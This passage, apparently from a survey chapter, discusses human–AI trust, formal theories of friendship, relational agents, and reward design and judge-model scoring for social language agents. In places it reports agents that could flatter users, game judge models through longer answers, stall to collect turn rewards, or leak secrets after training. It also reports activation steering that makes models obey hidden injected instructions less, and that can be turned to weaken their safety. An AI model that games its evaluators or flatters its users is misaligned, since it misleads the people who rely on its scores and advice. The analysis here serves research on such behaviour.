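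Asking the agent to explain itself is of limited help. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a fluent explanation can make people accept advice without revealing what the advice was based on, and that explanations don't consistently improve the joint performance of people and AI systems. Asking Ana to approve every step also has limits, because frequent requests tire her and her approval means little if she lacks the time or knowledge to judge. An agent can also mislead her by choosing which facts to mention, even if everything it says is true.

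They suggest basing an agent's statements of confidence on evidence of how it has performed on the task at hand, and judging success by whether people delegate, check and step in at the right times. User approval alone would be a poor measure, since a flattering agent would do well on it.

Ana needs to know which of the agent's letters to trust, as well as how much to trust the agent overall. Suppose the agent writes 100 letters, of which 80 are good, and Ana sends 80 and rejects 20. If she can't tell good letters from bad ones, she will send about 64 good letters and 16 bad ones, and reject 16 good ones, even though the share she sends matches the share that are good. To do better, she needs signs of which letters to doubt. An agent that claims to be 80% sure of every letter has the right average confidence but gives her no such sign. It would help her more by being sure of some letters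 and openly doubtful about others, provided that the doubtful ones really were worse.

Whether Ana should check a letter also depends on the stakes. She can send letters unread if a bad one would only waste a stamp, as with the plastic bottles, but she should read them if a bad one could lose her a teaching post, even when the agent is usually right. The robot's thresholds follow directly from its rewards, but a language agent would have to use what it knows about Ana to estimate how much each mistake would matter to her.

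### How far assistants trust their users

An agent can also trust its user. Suppose Ana tells her agent that she has passed an accounting exam, and the agent can't check. It could list the exam on her CV, or write the CV but leave a space for the exam until she supplies the certificate. Both responses help her, but only the first makes the agent's work depend on her honesty.

In *TRUSTMI* (October 2026), Lasnier, Froger and colleagues examined choices like this in several openly available language models. They applied Mayer's definition with the roles reversed. The assistant is vulnerable when it acts on a claim it can't verify, and its trust depends on the user's apparent ability, benevolence and integrity. They used pairs of responses in which both completed the user's request but only one relied on the user's claim. From these pairs, they learned how to make a model trust users more or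 less by adjusting its internal activity, without retraining it.

The adjustments could raise or lower trust, and they also affected situations that the pairs didn't cover. Models with lowered trust were less likely to carry out harmful requests or obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Moderate reductions left most of their ordinary usefulness intact, but stronger ones made some models too cautious. Raising trust generally made models less safe, so anyone able to alter a model's internal activity could use the same method to undermine its safety.

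Lasnier and colleagues make no claim about whether the models experience trust. The adjustment might partly change something related, such as general doubt or the tendency to agree with people. Their checks suggest the effect isn't simply a change in the tendency to agree or refuse, but didn't cover doubt. The conversations were artificial, and a judge model did much of the scoring.

An agent's trust needs to be well calibrated, just as a person's does. An agent that trusted everyone less would resist more tricks, but it would also question Ana about an exam she had passed. Lasnier and colleagues suggest setting trust separately for each source, so that an agent could rely on a verified user and remain wary of text from the web. Their results give this some support. Lowering trust in the material that contained hidden instructions protected against them, while lowering trust in the user alone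 did not help. But a single setting for each source would be too crude for Ana, who is a reliable source on her own exams but a poor one on whether any school would hire her.

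## Defining friendship and other lasting relationships

Ana's trust in a robot can change in the few minutes it takes to clear a table. A friendship takes longer to build, and the friends never finish building it. What they did before and what they expect to do later both affect how they should treat each other now.

If Ana tells her agent in March that she would like to teach, and it has forgotten by June, it has to ask again, and she may conclude that it wasn't listening. *Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore, 2008) lists persistent memory and a way to identify the user among the possible components of a system built for long relationships. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) cites a study of CareCall, a conversational system, in which long-term memory helped people feel familiar with the system and open up to it, but it also raised privacy concerns.

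An agent's best choice can depend on how likely it is to meet the other agent again. In the dilemma between Ana's and Ben's agents, suppose Ben's agent is honest until Ana's exaggerates once, and exaggerates forever after. If the chance of another round is always 0.9, the agents can expect ten rounds. Honesty then earns Ana's side 30, while exaggerating from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If the chance is only 0.2, honesty earns 3.75 and exaggerating earns 5.25. Both earn the same amount when the chance is 0.5. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which this probability made little difference to how often language models cooperated, although it strongly affects how often people do.

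Relationships also create obligations that differ from person to person. Ana might care equally about her sister and her neighbour, but only her sister can expect Ana to put her up for the night. A social preference weight can't represent this difference in obligations.

### A theory built on commitment

In *Toward a Commonsense Theory of Microsociology*, Jerry Hobbs, Alicia Sagae and Suzanne Wertheim tried to express such obligations in logic. They were developing software to teach cross-cultural communication, at first with Dari speakers from Afghan cities. Their theory of relationships has 63 axioms, which are rules a program can use to draw conclusions.

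The simplest relationship in the theory is acquaintance. Two people are acquainted if they have interacted at least once, remember it, and know enough about each other to recognise one another later. More useful relationships require commitment. A trapeze artist can plan to let go of her swing because her partner is committed to catching her. People normally do what they have committed to if it is within their power, so others can plan around it. The theory counts people as dependable if they have honoured all their commitments. Hobbs and colleagues mention advice to Americans in Afghanistan to promise simple things early and deliver on them, a strategy similar to that of a robot that lifts plastic bottles before it reaches for the glass.

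"Help" can mean three things in this theory:

- **Contributing to someone's goal, even by accident.** John McCain helped Barack Obama become president by choosing Sarah Palin as his running mate.
- **Intending to bring the goal about.** Someone who takes a drunk friend's car keys helps the friend to live and thrive, although losing the keys was no part of the friend's plan.
- **Making a shared plan in which the helper does much of the work.**

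A rival applicant who oversleeps helps Ana only by accident. An agent that hides adverts for warehouse jobs from her intends to help, and an agent that agrees with her on how to apply to schools shares a plan with her. The axioms require an intention to help but not an agreement, so they would count hiding the adverts as help even if Ana resented it.

People don't have enough good will to help everyone they believe has a goal. Hobbs and colleagues see many relationships as ways to make help more reliable between particular people.

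Their account of hosts and guests shows how this works. Some of a person's goals, such as finding a good doctor, are easy to achieve at home and difficult elsewhere. These goals are the person's "home advantage". A host is at home and a guest is away, and the host is normally committed to helping the guest with the goals in the guest's home advantage. The guest should avoid causing the host too much trouble, but a guest who accepts too little help insults the host's hospitality. Hosts may get nothing directly in return, but most people are away from home at some point, and hosts who follow the custom help to preserve it.

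### The axioms of friendship

Friendship gets six axioms. Each gives something that follows if one person is a friend of another, and each leaves something open.

| If Ana is Clara's friend | Left open |
|---|---|
| Ana knows certain things about Clara | Which things |
| Ana tells Clara certain things that she would not tell her otherwise | Which things |
| Ana and Clara meet | How often |
| If Ana believes that Clara has a goal, this causes Ana to help with it | The exceptions |
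| If Ana believes that Clara has a goal, this causes Ana to want it achieved too | The exceptions |
| Spending time with Clara makes Ana happy | The exceptions |

Friendship is usually mutual, but the axioms don't require this. It comes in degrees, and better friends generally know more about each other and are more likely to help.

The axiom about adopting a friend's goals explains the one about helping, since people generally act to achieve what they want. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate goal adoption with a job search. If a friend wants to find a good job, we normally want the friend to find one. So if Ana's agent is her friend and believes she wants to teach, it should come to want Ana to have a teaching post.

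If the agent misreads Ana's wishes, it will adopt the wrong goal. If it is friends with both Ana and Ben and they want the same post, it will adopt two goals that can't both be achieved. Social preference weights would let it choose between these goals, but the axiom only makes it more likely to help the better friend.

### Exceptions and cultures

Nearly every axiom about how people will treat each other contains a clause meaning "other things being equal". Without it, a single refused favour would imply that the axiom was false or that the two people were not friends. But friends may refuse because they are ill, want the same job, or think the plan is dangerous. No list of such reasons would be complete, so Hobbs and colleagues use the clause as a placeholder that others can fill in.

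The definition of friendship varies by culture. In some cultures, people expect friends to help them cheat on a test, because friends help in times of trouble and a test is a time of trouble. In others, people would be very reluctant to ask. If Ana asks her agent to answer the questions in her accounting exam, an axiom that friends help each other doesn't settle what a friend would do, so the agent's builder has to decide whether exams are an exception.

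The axioms about knowing, telling and meeting have no such clause, but they are just as open. Each refers to a set of facts or meetings that, as written, could be empty, so two friends who never met again would satisfy the axiom about meeting. The definition of home advantage, by contrast, explicitly rules out an empty set.

Hobbs and colleagues intend to fill in these sets separately for each culture. In their example, Americans tend to talk openly with people they have just met, but expect to see their friends less often than people in the Middle East do. Someone from the Middle East may therefore take an American's openness as a sign of friendship and feel offended when no visits follow.

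Although these gaps are reasonable in a vocabulary for describing many cultures, they are a serious weakness in an agent's specification. Until somebody specifies the exceptions, an agent that never helps Ana can treat every request as an exception.

### Does this define friendship?

The theory defines a shared plan with an "if and only if", so a program can conclude that a group has a shared plan when all the conditions hold. The friendship axioms work in only one direction, so a program can infer from a friendship that the friends will probably help each other, but it can't infer a friendship from the help. The theory therefore lists signs of friendship without defining it. Hobbs and colleagues say they take this approach with many of their basic concepts, which they "characterize" with axioms instead of defining.

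A program can still infer that two people are probably friends. Hobbs and colleagues assume it will use weighted abduction, a method for finding the explanation of its observations that takes the least for granted. If Ana and Clara meet every week and share secrets, friendship is a good explanation, but Clara could instead be Ana's therapist.

Meeting every condition on the list may not be enough to make someone a friend, although people also judge friendship by such signs. A paid companion might know Ana's secrets, visit daily, want her to do well and enjoy her company, yet leave the day the wages stopped. The axioms partly exclude this person, because Ana's having a goal is supposed to cause the help, and here the wages seem to be the cause. But her goal also plays a part, since without it there would be nothing to help with. Hobbs and colleagues treat the cause as whichever factor is central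 in the context, so whether the axioms exclude the companion depends on who is asking.

An AI agent could meet most of the conditions easily. Ana's agent knows her work history, talks to her every evening, and may have her goals in its reward function. Confiding in her is harder because it has few secrets, and whether it can be happy is controversial. Even if it met both of these conditions, the axioms would not account for the wrong a friend does by losing interest without a word. If the agent lost interest in Ana because its maker changed its reward function overnight, the axioms would treat this only as a failed prediction about the agent.

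The axiom about hosts is better on this point because it includes a commitment to the guest, while the friendship axioms include none. Adding a commitment would bring them closer to what people mean by friendship, although an agent can only keep it if its maker lets it.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe politeness as partly a "benign pretense of friendship", which can bring some of friendship's benefits. They therefore accept that people can show the signs of friendship without being friends. An agent can produce these signs more easily than it can become a friend, so the list is probably more useful for recognising friendships and behaving acceptably within them than as a goal to maximise.

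### Choosing which goals to adopt

Under the Hobbs theory, friends adopt each other's goals unless something prevents it. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance, 2020) considers a wider range of responses. It borrows a model from family therapy in which people's "relational styles" are rules for combining their own goals with someone else's.

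In their example, Fred and Barney are deciding what to do. Fred would like to watch a film or play cards, and Barney suggests a film or tea in the garden. They could also go out, which neither has suggested. Each option therefore falls into one of four groups: both want it (film), only Fred does (cards), only Barney does (tea), or neither does (going out). Fred's style determines which groups he accepts after hearing Barney. With four yes-or-no choices, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible styles, including these:

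| Fred's style | Groups he accepts | What he now wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer | Both | Film |
| Maintains his own wishes | Both, only Fred | Film or cards |
| Accepts the other's wishes | Both, only Barney | Film or tea |
| Accepts both sets of wishes | Both, only Fred, only Barney | Film, cards or tea |
| "Pseudoaltruist" | Only Barney, neither | Tea or going out |
| Accepts only what neither suggested | Neither | Going out |

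Fred, the pseudoaltruist, has reversed his own wishes, so he would want tea or going out regardless of what Barney had suggested. He looks obliging because he gives up cards and accepts tea, and an observer who only counted how often he gave way would miss the reversal.

De Giacomo and Lespérance build these styles into a logic in which agents rank their goals by priority. Fred's wish for a film or cards serves his broader goal of doing something with Barney. He keeps the broader goal when his wish changes, so rejecting every suggestion leads him to go out instead of giving up on the evening. The new wish takes the old one's place in the ranking, and he acts on it only if it is compatible with what he knows and with his higher-priority goals.

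This ranking can specify the exceptions that Hobbs and colleagues left open. Suppose Ana's agent accepts her wishes but ranks honesty above them. If she asks it to take her exam, it can adopt this as a wish without acting on it. If the builder instead ranks helping her above honesty, the agent takes the exam. The two cultures' views of cheating then correspond to two rankings of the same goals.

The styles are less convincing as a full account of a relationship. Each one depends only on the current proposals, so Fred and Barney can't agree on a film tonight in return for tea next week. De Giacomo and Lespérance cite studies in which people used all sixteen styles, mostly maintaining their own wishes or sharing. They leave for future work how an agent should choose a style and change it over time, and they haven't tested the theory in applications.

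### Relational agents

Other researchers built agents that people could have relationships with and measured the results. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Rosalind Picard, 2005) defined relational agents as computational artifacts designed to build long-term social and emotional relationships with their users, a definition later work still uses. The paper drew on a view in social psychology that a relationship is a pattern of interaction particular to two people, in which a change in one produces a change in the other.

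A month-long study of Laura, an animated exercise adviser, had 101 participants in three groups. One group talked every day to a version of Laura that made small talk and jokes, showed empathy, and referred back to earlier conversations. Another talked to a version that gave the same exercise advice without most of this behaviour. The third group did not use Laura but got the same educational material and progress charts.

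| Measure near the end of the month | Relational Laura | Task-only Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura (1–7) | 4.64 | 4.33 |
| Agreement with Laura on goals (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Liking for Laura (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.61 |
| Chose a sentimental farewell | 69% | 35% |
| Days per week with over 30 minutes' activity | 6.22 | 6.25 |

People felt closer to the relational Laura and were keener to continue working with her. But they didn't agree with her more about their goals or exercise more. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a stronger bond may not be enough without more agreement on goals and tasks. They add that the study may have been too small and short to detect an effect on exercise.

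Many participants also found the conversations repetitive, which annoyed some and made a few less motivated to exercise. *Maintaining Engagement in Long-term Interventions with Relational Agents* (Bickmore, Schulman and Yin, 2010) reports two further randomised experiments on how an agent's behaviour affects people's engagement over time. The problem persisted in later chatbots. *Private Etymology* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks. Their enjoyment fell, and their feelings of friendship stayed low.

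Some people form strong attachments to chatbots, but these may be one-sided. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) cites research on the companion app Replika in which some users came to depend on the chatbot emotionally and felt obliged to attend to what they saw as its needs. These users took on a friend's obligations towards a system that had made no commitment to them, so a stronger attachment is not always a sign of a better relationship.

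### Training on short interactions

Modern language models repeat themselves less than Laura did, but their makers train them mostly on fairly short interactions. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) argue that this makes them fail in long ones. They imagine a team leader, Alice, who spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate to her colleagues. It still sends curt messages under pressure and assigns work unfairly to people who have told it about personal constraints. Her colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant never asks, and Alice gives up on it.

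In this story, the assistant has failed to apply guidance from weeks earlier. It has also changed how people treat it, creating a situation that its training data may not contain. People seldom hide their constraints from a considerate human assistant, so conversations between people offer few examples of how to get someone to share them again.

More data would not easily fix this. If two partners each choose between two actions, every round has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 possible histories after five rounds and more than 10³⁰ after fifty. People may respond differently to each history, so an agent that only copies them would need examples of an impossible number of histories. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows how two assumptions about people could reduce the data needed.

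One assumption, consistency, is that over time people do nearly as well as if they had known their partner's average behaviour and chosen the best single action against it. The other, compatibility, is that two members of the same population usually reach an outcome about as good as a stable one that no other stable outcome beats for both people. An outcome is stable if neither person would gain by changing their behaviour alone.

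Consistency alone is not enough, because two adaptable people can settle into a bad habit that neither can improve on their own. Nor is compatibility, because people might greet each other with a sort of secret handshake and then never again cooperate with anyone who makes a mistake, so an outsider would have to copy them perfectly.

If both assumptions hold, an agent can use a strategy called imitate-then-commit. It copies people just long enough to learn what its partner prefers, then commits to a fixed way of acting, chosen so that the partner's best response is also good for the partner. Suppose one of Alice's colleagues gets 3 points from mentioning a constraint if the assistant respects it, 0 if it doesn't, and 1 from saying nothing. If the assistant commits to respecting constraints more than a third of the time, the colleague does better on average by speaking up. A consistent colleague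 will eventually adapt, so the assistant doesn't need to know how people behave after every possible history.

Çelikok and colleagues prove this result as a theorem and report no experiment. The theorem also relies on demanding assumptions. The colleague has to discover that the assistant has improved, even though he has stopped giving it constraints to respect. The training data must include each person's private preferences, which real conversations rarely reveal in full. Once the agent has committed, it stops learning, so it would miss changes in what its partner wants, and people do change over a long friendship.

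The standard of success is also low. The agent aims to minimise "altruistic regret", which is how far its partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in its worst stable outcome. In the dilemma between Ana's and Ben's agents, the only stable outcome of a single round is for both to exaggerate. Two agents that exaggerated forever would therefore have no altruistic regret, even though both would be better off being honest. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can rule out mutual cooperation in this game. The theory fits situations where a newcomer needs to learn good conventions that people already have, but it doesn't explain how two parties could build a better relationship than those conventions allow.

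### Forty episodes with the same partner

Language models get worse over long series of interactions. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) had models play pairs of characters through 40 consecutive episodes, with private goals in each. Some episodes depended on earlier ones. For instance, a character who had already given to one charity might be harder to persuade to give to another. A judge model scored how believable each character was and how fully it achieved its goals.

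When the models had full transcripts of the earlier episodes, both scores declined over the series for every model tested, while people's scores stayed high. The models repeated sentences, took on the other character's personality, or confused the current episode with a previous one. They did much better with a 200- to 300-word summary of each episode that recorded what had happened, which negotiation techniques had worked and what the character had learned about its partner.

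The improvement suggests that part of the trouble was finding the relevant facts in a long transcript. Better memory could fix that without any change in training, so the results support Çelikok and colleagues less than they first seem to. The models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1) are also old, and newer ones may handle long transcripts better.

But summaries weren't enough in harder episodes that Goel and Zhu wrote by hand, where success required understanding the shared history. The models stayed in character, but their goal scores fell significantly, and even the best model did worse than people. An agent with the same weakness might remember that Ana wants to teach and that a school has turned her down, and still suggest that school again.

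## Language agents that pursue social goals stated in words

Goel and Zhu built their forty-episode test on SOTOPIA, a simulated social environment that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Agents in SOTOPIA get their goals as sentences, such as "persuade your friend to watch a comedy". Another language model, the judge model, reads the finished conversation and scores how far each agent achieved its goal. Researchers therefore don't need to write a formula for persuasion or friendship, but the judge model's scoring in effect defines the goal, so any flaw in the scoring is also a flaw in the definition.

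### Seven scores for one conversation

A SOTOPIA task has a scenario, two characters with short profiles, and a private goal for each character. Two language models play the characters for up to about 20 turns, and a turn can be a remark or an action such as a smile or a hug. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which an agent sees everything said so far but not its partner's goal, beliefs or emotions. The full set has 90 scenarios, including a hard subset of 14.

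The judge model scores each character on seven dimensions. The last column of the table shows an example that Yu and colleagues gave their human raters, in which Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy. He gives reasons, adapts them to Noah's replies and offers to buy Noah a bubble tea, and Noah agrees. Donovan also keeps it secret that he released classified government information online.

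| Dimension | Scale | What the judge looks for | Donovan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural, consistent behaviour | 9 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 2 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Secrets revealed | 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Moral rules or laws broken | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money or goods gained or lost | −1 |
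| Goal | 0 to 10 | Progress towards the private goal | 9 |

The overall score is the average of the seven, which is 3.1 for Donovan. Two of the scales have a maximum of 0, so the highest possible average is 5.7, and an average near 4 is better than it looks. The dimensions also affect the average unequally. Leaking a critical secret can lower it by 1.4, as much as failing completely at the goal, while improving a relationship can raise it by at most 0.7.

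### When goals and relationships come apart

Donovan did well on both his goal and his friendship. If he had instead badgered Noah until Noah gave in, annoyed, his goal score might still be 9, but his relationship score might be −3. If he had gracefully agreed to watch Noah's favourite film, he might have scored 1 for his goal and 3 for the relationship. Assuming he buys no tea in either case and the other scores stay the same, he averages 2.4 for badgering and 2.1 for giving way. Badgering therefore gets the higher overall score, even though most people would rather be friends with someone who gave way.

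Researchers usually report the goal and relationship scores separately for this reason. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two conversations in which only the goal score differed. Ethan has to tell Benjamin, whose long turns are spoiling a board game, that the group needs to play faster, and propose a solution without offending him. The judge scores the goal as 0 or 1 and the change in the relationship from −1 to 1.

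When an untrained model played Ethan, Ethan told Benjamin to take his time. Benjamin noticed the problem himself and promised to keep to one minute. Ethan scored 0 for his goal and +0.6 for the relationship. When a trained model played Ethan, he suggested a timer and agreed with Benjamin on ninety seconds. Benjamin kept to the limit and asked for reminders. Ethan scored 1 for his goal and again +0.6 for the relationship.

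The game sped up both times. The untrained Ethan failed because his goal was to raise the matter and propose a solution himself. If his goal had been worded "get Benjamin to play faster", he might have passed. The contrast was also partly due to luck, because in the second conversation Benjamin had already invited the others to call a timer.

### How far to trust the judge

A judge model's scores are valid only if they track how people would judge the same conversations. Yu and colleagues tested this with three agents they had trained in different ways. Four in-house raters scored 28 conversations per agent without knowing which agent they were scoring.

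| How the agent learned | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then training on its own best conversations | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewards for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People and GPT-4o ranked the agents in the same order, and their scores for individual conversations had correlations of 0.67 to 0.87. But GPT-4o gave higher scores, especially to the last agent. Adding rewards for relationships and knowledge raised the score by 0.60 when GPT-4o rated the conversations, but by 0.09 when people did. The human figures are rough because they come from so few conversations, but they give little support to the claim that the extra rewards made the agent much better at achieving goals.

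Yu and colleagues argue that their agent did not learn to exploit the judge, because its advantage persisted with five different partner models and five different judge models. This makes it unlikely that the agent found a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but all five judges could share a weakness, such as the tendency to favour longer answers that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023. The best agent averaged 77 words per utterance, compared with 37 for an agent trained only by imitation. Yu and colleagues take the longer utterances as a sign of richer conversation, which they may be, but the scores don't show whether the judges rewarded richness or length.

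Judge models also differ in how strict they are. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three judge models to score the same 450 conversations for each of four agents. All three ranked the agents in the same order on goals, but the best agent's score ranged from 4.2 to 5.6 depending on the judge. The paper acknowledges that agreement between judge models doesn't show that people would agree with them.

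Asking a narrower question seems to help. The judge in Wang and colleagues' study gives a 1 only if it can quote a passage in which the partner clearly confirms the goal, and it counts polite remarks like "that sounds nice" as failure. Three people rated 100 of these conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. However, this rule gives no credit for partial success, and it suits some goals better than others, since someone can comfort a grieving friend without the friend saying so.

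### What one conversation can show about a relationship

The human raters read a transcript of the conversation. Language models played both characters, so neither participant could report liking the other more or less afterwards. A high correlation therefore shows that the judge's ratings are similar to those of people reading a transcript, but it doesn't show how a person in Noah's place would have felt.

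A relationship score also covers only the change from the start of a conversation to its end. If Ana's agent promises to check the teaching adverts every morning, a judge would probably raise its relationship score for that conversation, and the score would not fall if the agent forgot the next day. Keeping commitments, remembering what someone said months ago and helping when it is inconvenient are central to a friendship, but a conversation of 20 turns gives little opportunity to observe them.

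LIFELONG-SOTOPIA covers a longer period, but neither of its scores measures whether the characters grow closer. AgentSense, which Mou and colleagues published in 2025, covers more varied situations instead of a longer period. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1,225 scenarios built from 245 templates drawn from film and television scripts. Some scenarios have more than two characters, and some require an agent to work out private information from hints. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an untrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters got a higher average relationship score than GPT-5.5, a far more capable model (51.8 compared with 49.0, on a scale from −100 to 100). GPT-5.5 achieved more goals, 92% compared with 86%. The small model may be more pleasant company, or it may agree with people more readily, which can easily raise the score for one conversation even if the relationship is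 no better.

### Credit for each utterance

An agent can learn from such scores by reinforcement learning, but a single score for a whole conversation is a poor guide to what it should have said. Donovan's 9 might be due to his arguments, the tea or Noah's easy-going nature. Sotopia-RL, the method of Yu and colleagues, divides the credit afterwards. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and rates how important each of the agent's utterances was to the result, from 0 to 3. Dividing by 3 gives a credit *A* between 0 and 1. The reward for utterance *t* on dimension *d* is then:

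*r*(*t*, *d*) = *G*(*d*) × *A*(*t*, *d*)

*G*(*d*) is the final score on that dimension. Several utterances can each get full credit, since the credits don't have to add up to 1. The method next rescales the rewards on each dimension to run from 0 to 1, and averages the dimensions:

*r̃*(*t*, *d*) = (*r*(*t*, *d*) − min) / (max − min)

reward(*t*) = [*r̃*(*t*, goal) + *r̃*(*t*, relationship) + *r̃*(*t*, knowledge)] / 3

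Suppose that Donovan made three remarks and that the lowest and highest rewards in the training data match the ends of the scales. His final scores were 9 for the goal, 3 for the relationship and 2 for knowledge. Each cell in the table lists the figures for these dimensions in the same order.

| Remark | Credit | Credit × final score | Rescaled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about Noah's week | 0, 2/3, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.30 |
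| Argues for the comedy | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 6, 0, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Offers to buy tea | 1, 1, 0 | 9, 3, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.57 |

If only the goal counted, asking about Noah's week would earn nothing, but averaging across dimensions gives an agent a reason to ask. The reward also depends on the final score. If Noah had mostly refused and the goal score had been 3, the offer of tea would have earned 0.3 on the goal dimension instead of 0.9.

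This works only if the minimum and maximum come from many conversations, and the published formula is unclear on this point. If they came from a single conversation, *G* would appear in every term and cancel out. The most important remark in a failed negotiation would then receive the same reward on the goal dimension as the most important remark in a successful one.

GPT-4o assigns credit with hindsight, which an agent doesn't have while it is talking, so Yu and colleagues train a separate reward model to predict an utterance's reward from the conversation so far. They first train the agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. They then have it write 16 alternative replies at the same point in a conversation and train it to favor those with an above-average predicted reward.

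Rating utterances in hindsight made a large difference. On the hard set, with an imitation-trained model as the partner, the agent scored 7.81 for goals when trained on hindsight ratings. It scored 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing what came next, slightly below the 6.76 it had reached by imitation. Giving every utterance the full goal score lowered the result further, to 5.61, because the agent then learned to repeat its useless remarks along with its good ones.

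With GPT-4o as the partner, the agent scored 7.17 on the hard set and 8.31 on the full set. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 when it took the agent's place. The agent's scores are impressive for a model of this size, but it ranked first among the models compared only on the hard set. On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42, and the same small model trained with another method, EPO, scored 8.41. The agent's lead over GPT-4o on the hard set is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but the agent scored 7.39 in a further test with the same partner and judge, and that 0.22-point difference between tests is larger than the 0.20-point lead.

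Different partners and judges change the scores far more:

| Who tested Sotopia-RL | Partner | Judge model | Full set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.31 | 7.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | average of four models | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 6.53 | 5.09 |
| Gong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 4.79 | 3.00 |

Wang and colleagues retrained the agent, and their version may account for part of the drop. Gong and colleagues used the published model. An agent with a goal score of 8 in one study may therefore be no more capable than an agent with a score of 5 in another.

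Sotopia-RL training also made the agent reveal more of what it was supposed to keep secret. On the full set, its secret score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after Sotopia-RL. The reward didn't include secrets. The overall score still rose from 3.55 to 3.94 because the secret score is only one of its seven components.

### Training on whole conversations

Sotopia-RL improves one reply at a time and relies on its reward model to predict the reply's later effects. SocialRL, published in September 2026, trains on the sum of rewards over a whole conversation. It discounts later rewards by 5% per turn, so a success worth 1 at the tenth turn adds 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, to the total for the opening remark. An agent can learn that small talk helps it succeed later even if no rater recognised its importance.

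SocialRL trains a second network to estimate, from the conversation so far, how much reward is still to come. An utterance counts as good if the reward that follows is higher than this estimate. A cautious compromise would be disappointing if the speakers were close to agreement by the sixth turn, but an achievement if they were arguing. Comparing both cases with the same average reward would miss this difference.

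The result of a conversation comes late, so every turn earns a smaller reward as well:

turn reward = 0.3 × (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₆*r*₆)

The final turn adds the outcome score. The six *r* values measure goal advancement, strategic positioning, relational attunement (how well the agent handles the other party's feelings), consistency with the character, coherence with the conversation, and the quality of the turn. For each dimension, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria that fit the moment, and *r* is the share of them that the utterance meets. For Ethan at the board game, one criterion might be whether he proposes a concrete limit.

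The weights *w* add up to 1 and change as the conversation progresses. Early on, coherence, character and rapport matter most. In the middle, the weight shifts to the goal and strategy. At the end, the agent should resolve the matter while preserving the relationship. The reward model determines which stage a conversation has reached.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of this design to see which ones mattered, using Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and GPT-5.5 as its partner.

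| Version | Goals achieved | Relationship change (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5% | 45.8 |
| Full SocialRL | 63.3% | 51.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% | 46.0 |
| Same six weights throughout | 58.7% | 47.2 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 48.6 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 40.1 |

The reward at each turn matters most, since without it the agent hardly improved. Changing the weights by stage also helps, but less. Without the reward for relational attunement, the agent still achieved most of its goals, but its partners regarded it less favourably than they did the untrained model. Apparently, an agent won't maintain a relationship just because doing so might help it achieve its goal.

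The turn rewards also give the agent a questionable incentive to delay success. Suppose that each of its utterances passes 80% of the criteria, for a reward of 0.24 per turn, and that success ends the conversation and adds 1. With the discount, the agent earns about 1.9 in total if it succeeds at the fifth turn and about 3.1 if it succeeds at the fifteenth. The criteria for turn quality penalise needless stalling, which should limit the problem, but only if the reward model detects the stalling.

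### Goals at the expense of relationships

Wang and colleagues used 259 scenarios held out of the training data to compare SocialRL with other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are averages over four partner models.

| Agent | Goals achieved | Relationship change (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 31.1 |
| Imitation | 47.4% | 29.2 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 26.0 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 35.8 |
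| GPT-5.5, without this training | 69.0% | 38.8 |

Imitation and Sotopia-RL each raised the goal score and lowered the relationship score. Sotopia-RL scored slightly higher than imitation on goals but clearly lower on relationships, even though its reward includes relationships. SocialRL improved both scores. GPT-5.5 still scored higher on both without this training, which suggests that general ability matters more here than a specialised reward. But it is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training would help a model of its size.

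In the same study, Sotopia-RL scored slightly higher than imitation on relationships in the full SOTOPIA set, the hard set and AgentSense, so its poor relationship result is not a general pattern. SocialRL's improvements are also uneven. On the hard set with GPT-5.5 as the partner, two of the four models that Wang and colleagues trained became worse at achieving their goals and better at relationships. One of them, Qwen3-8B, fell from 6.58 to 5.94 for goals while its relationship score rose from −0.07 to 0.26. This looks like an example of excessive compromise, which Wang and colleagues list among the method's remaining problems.

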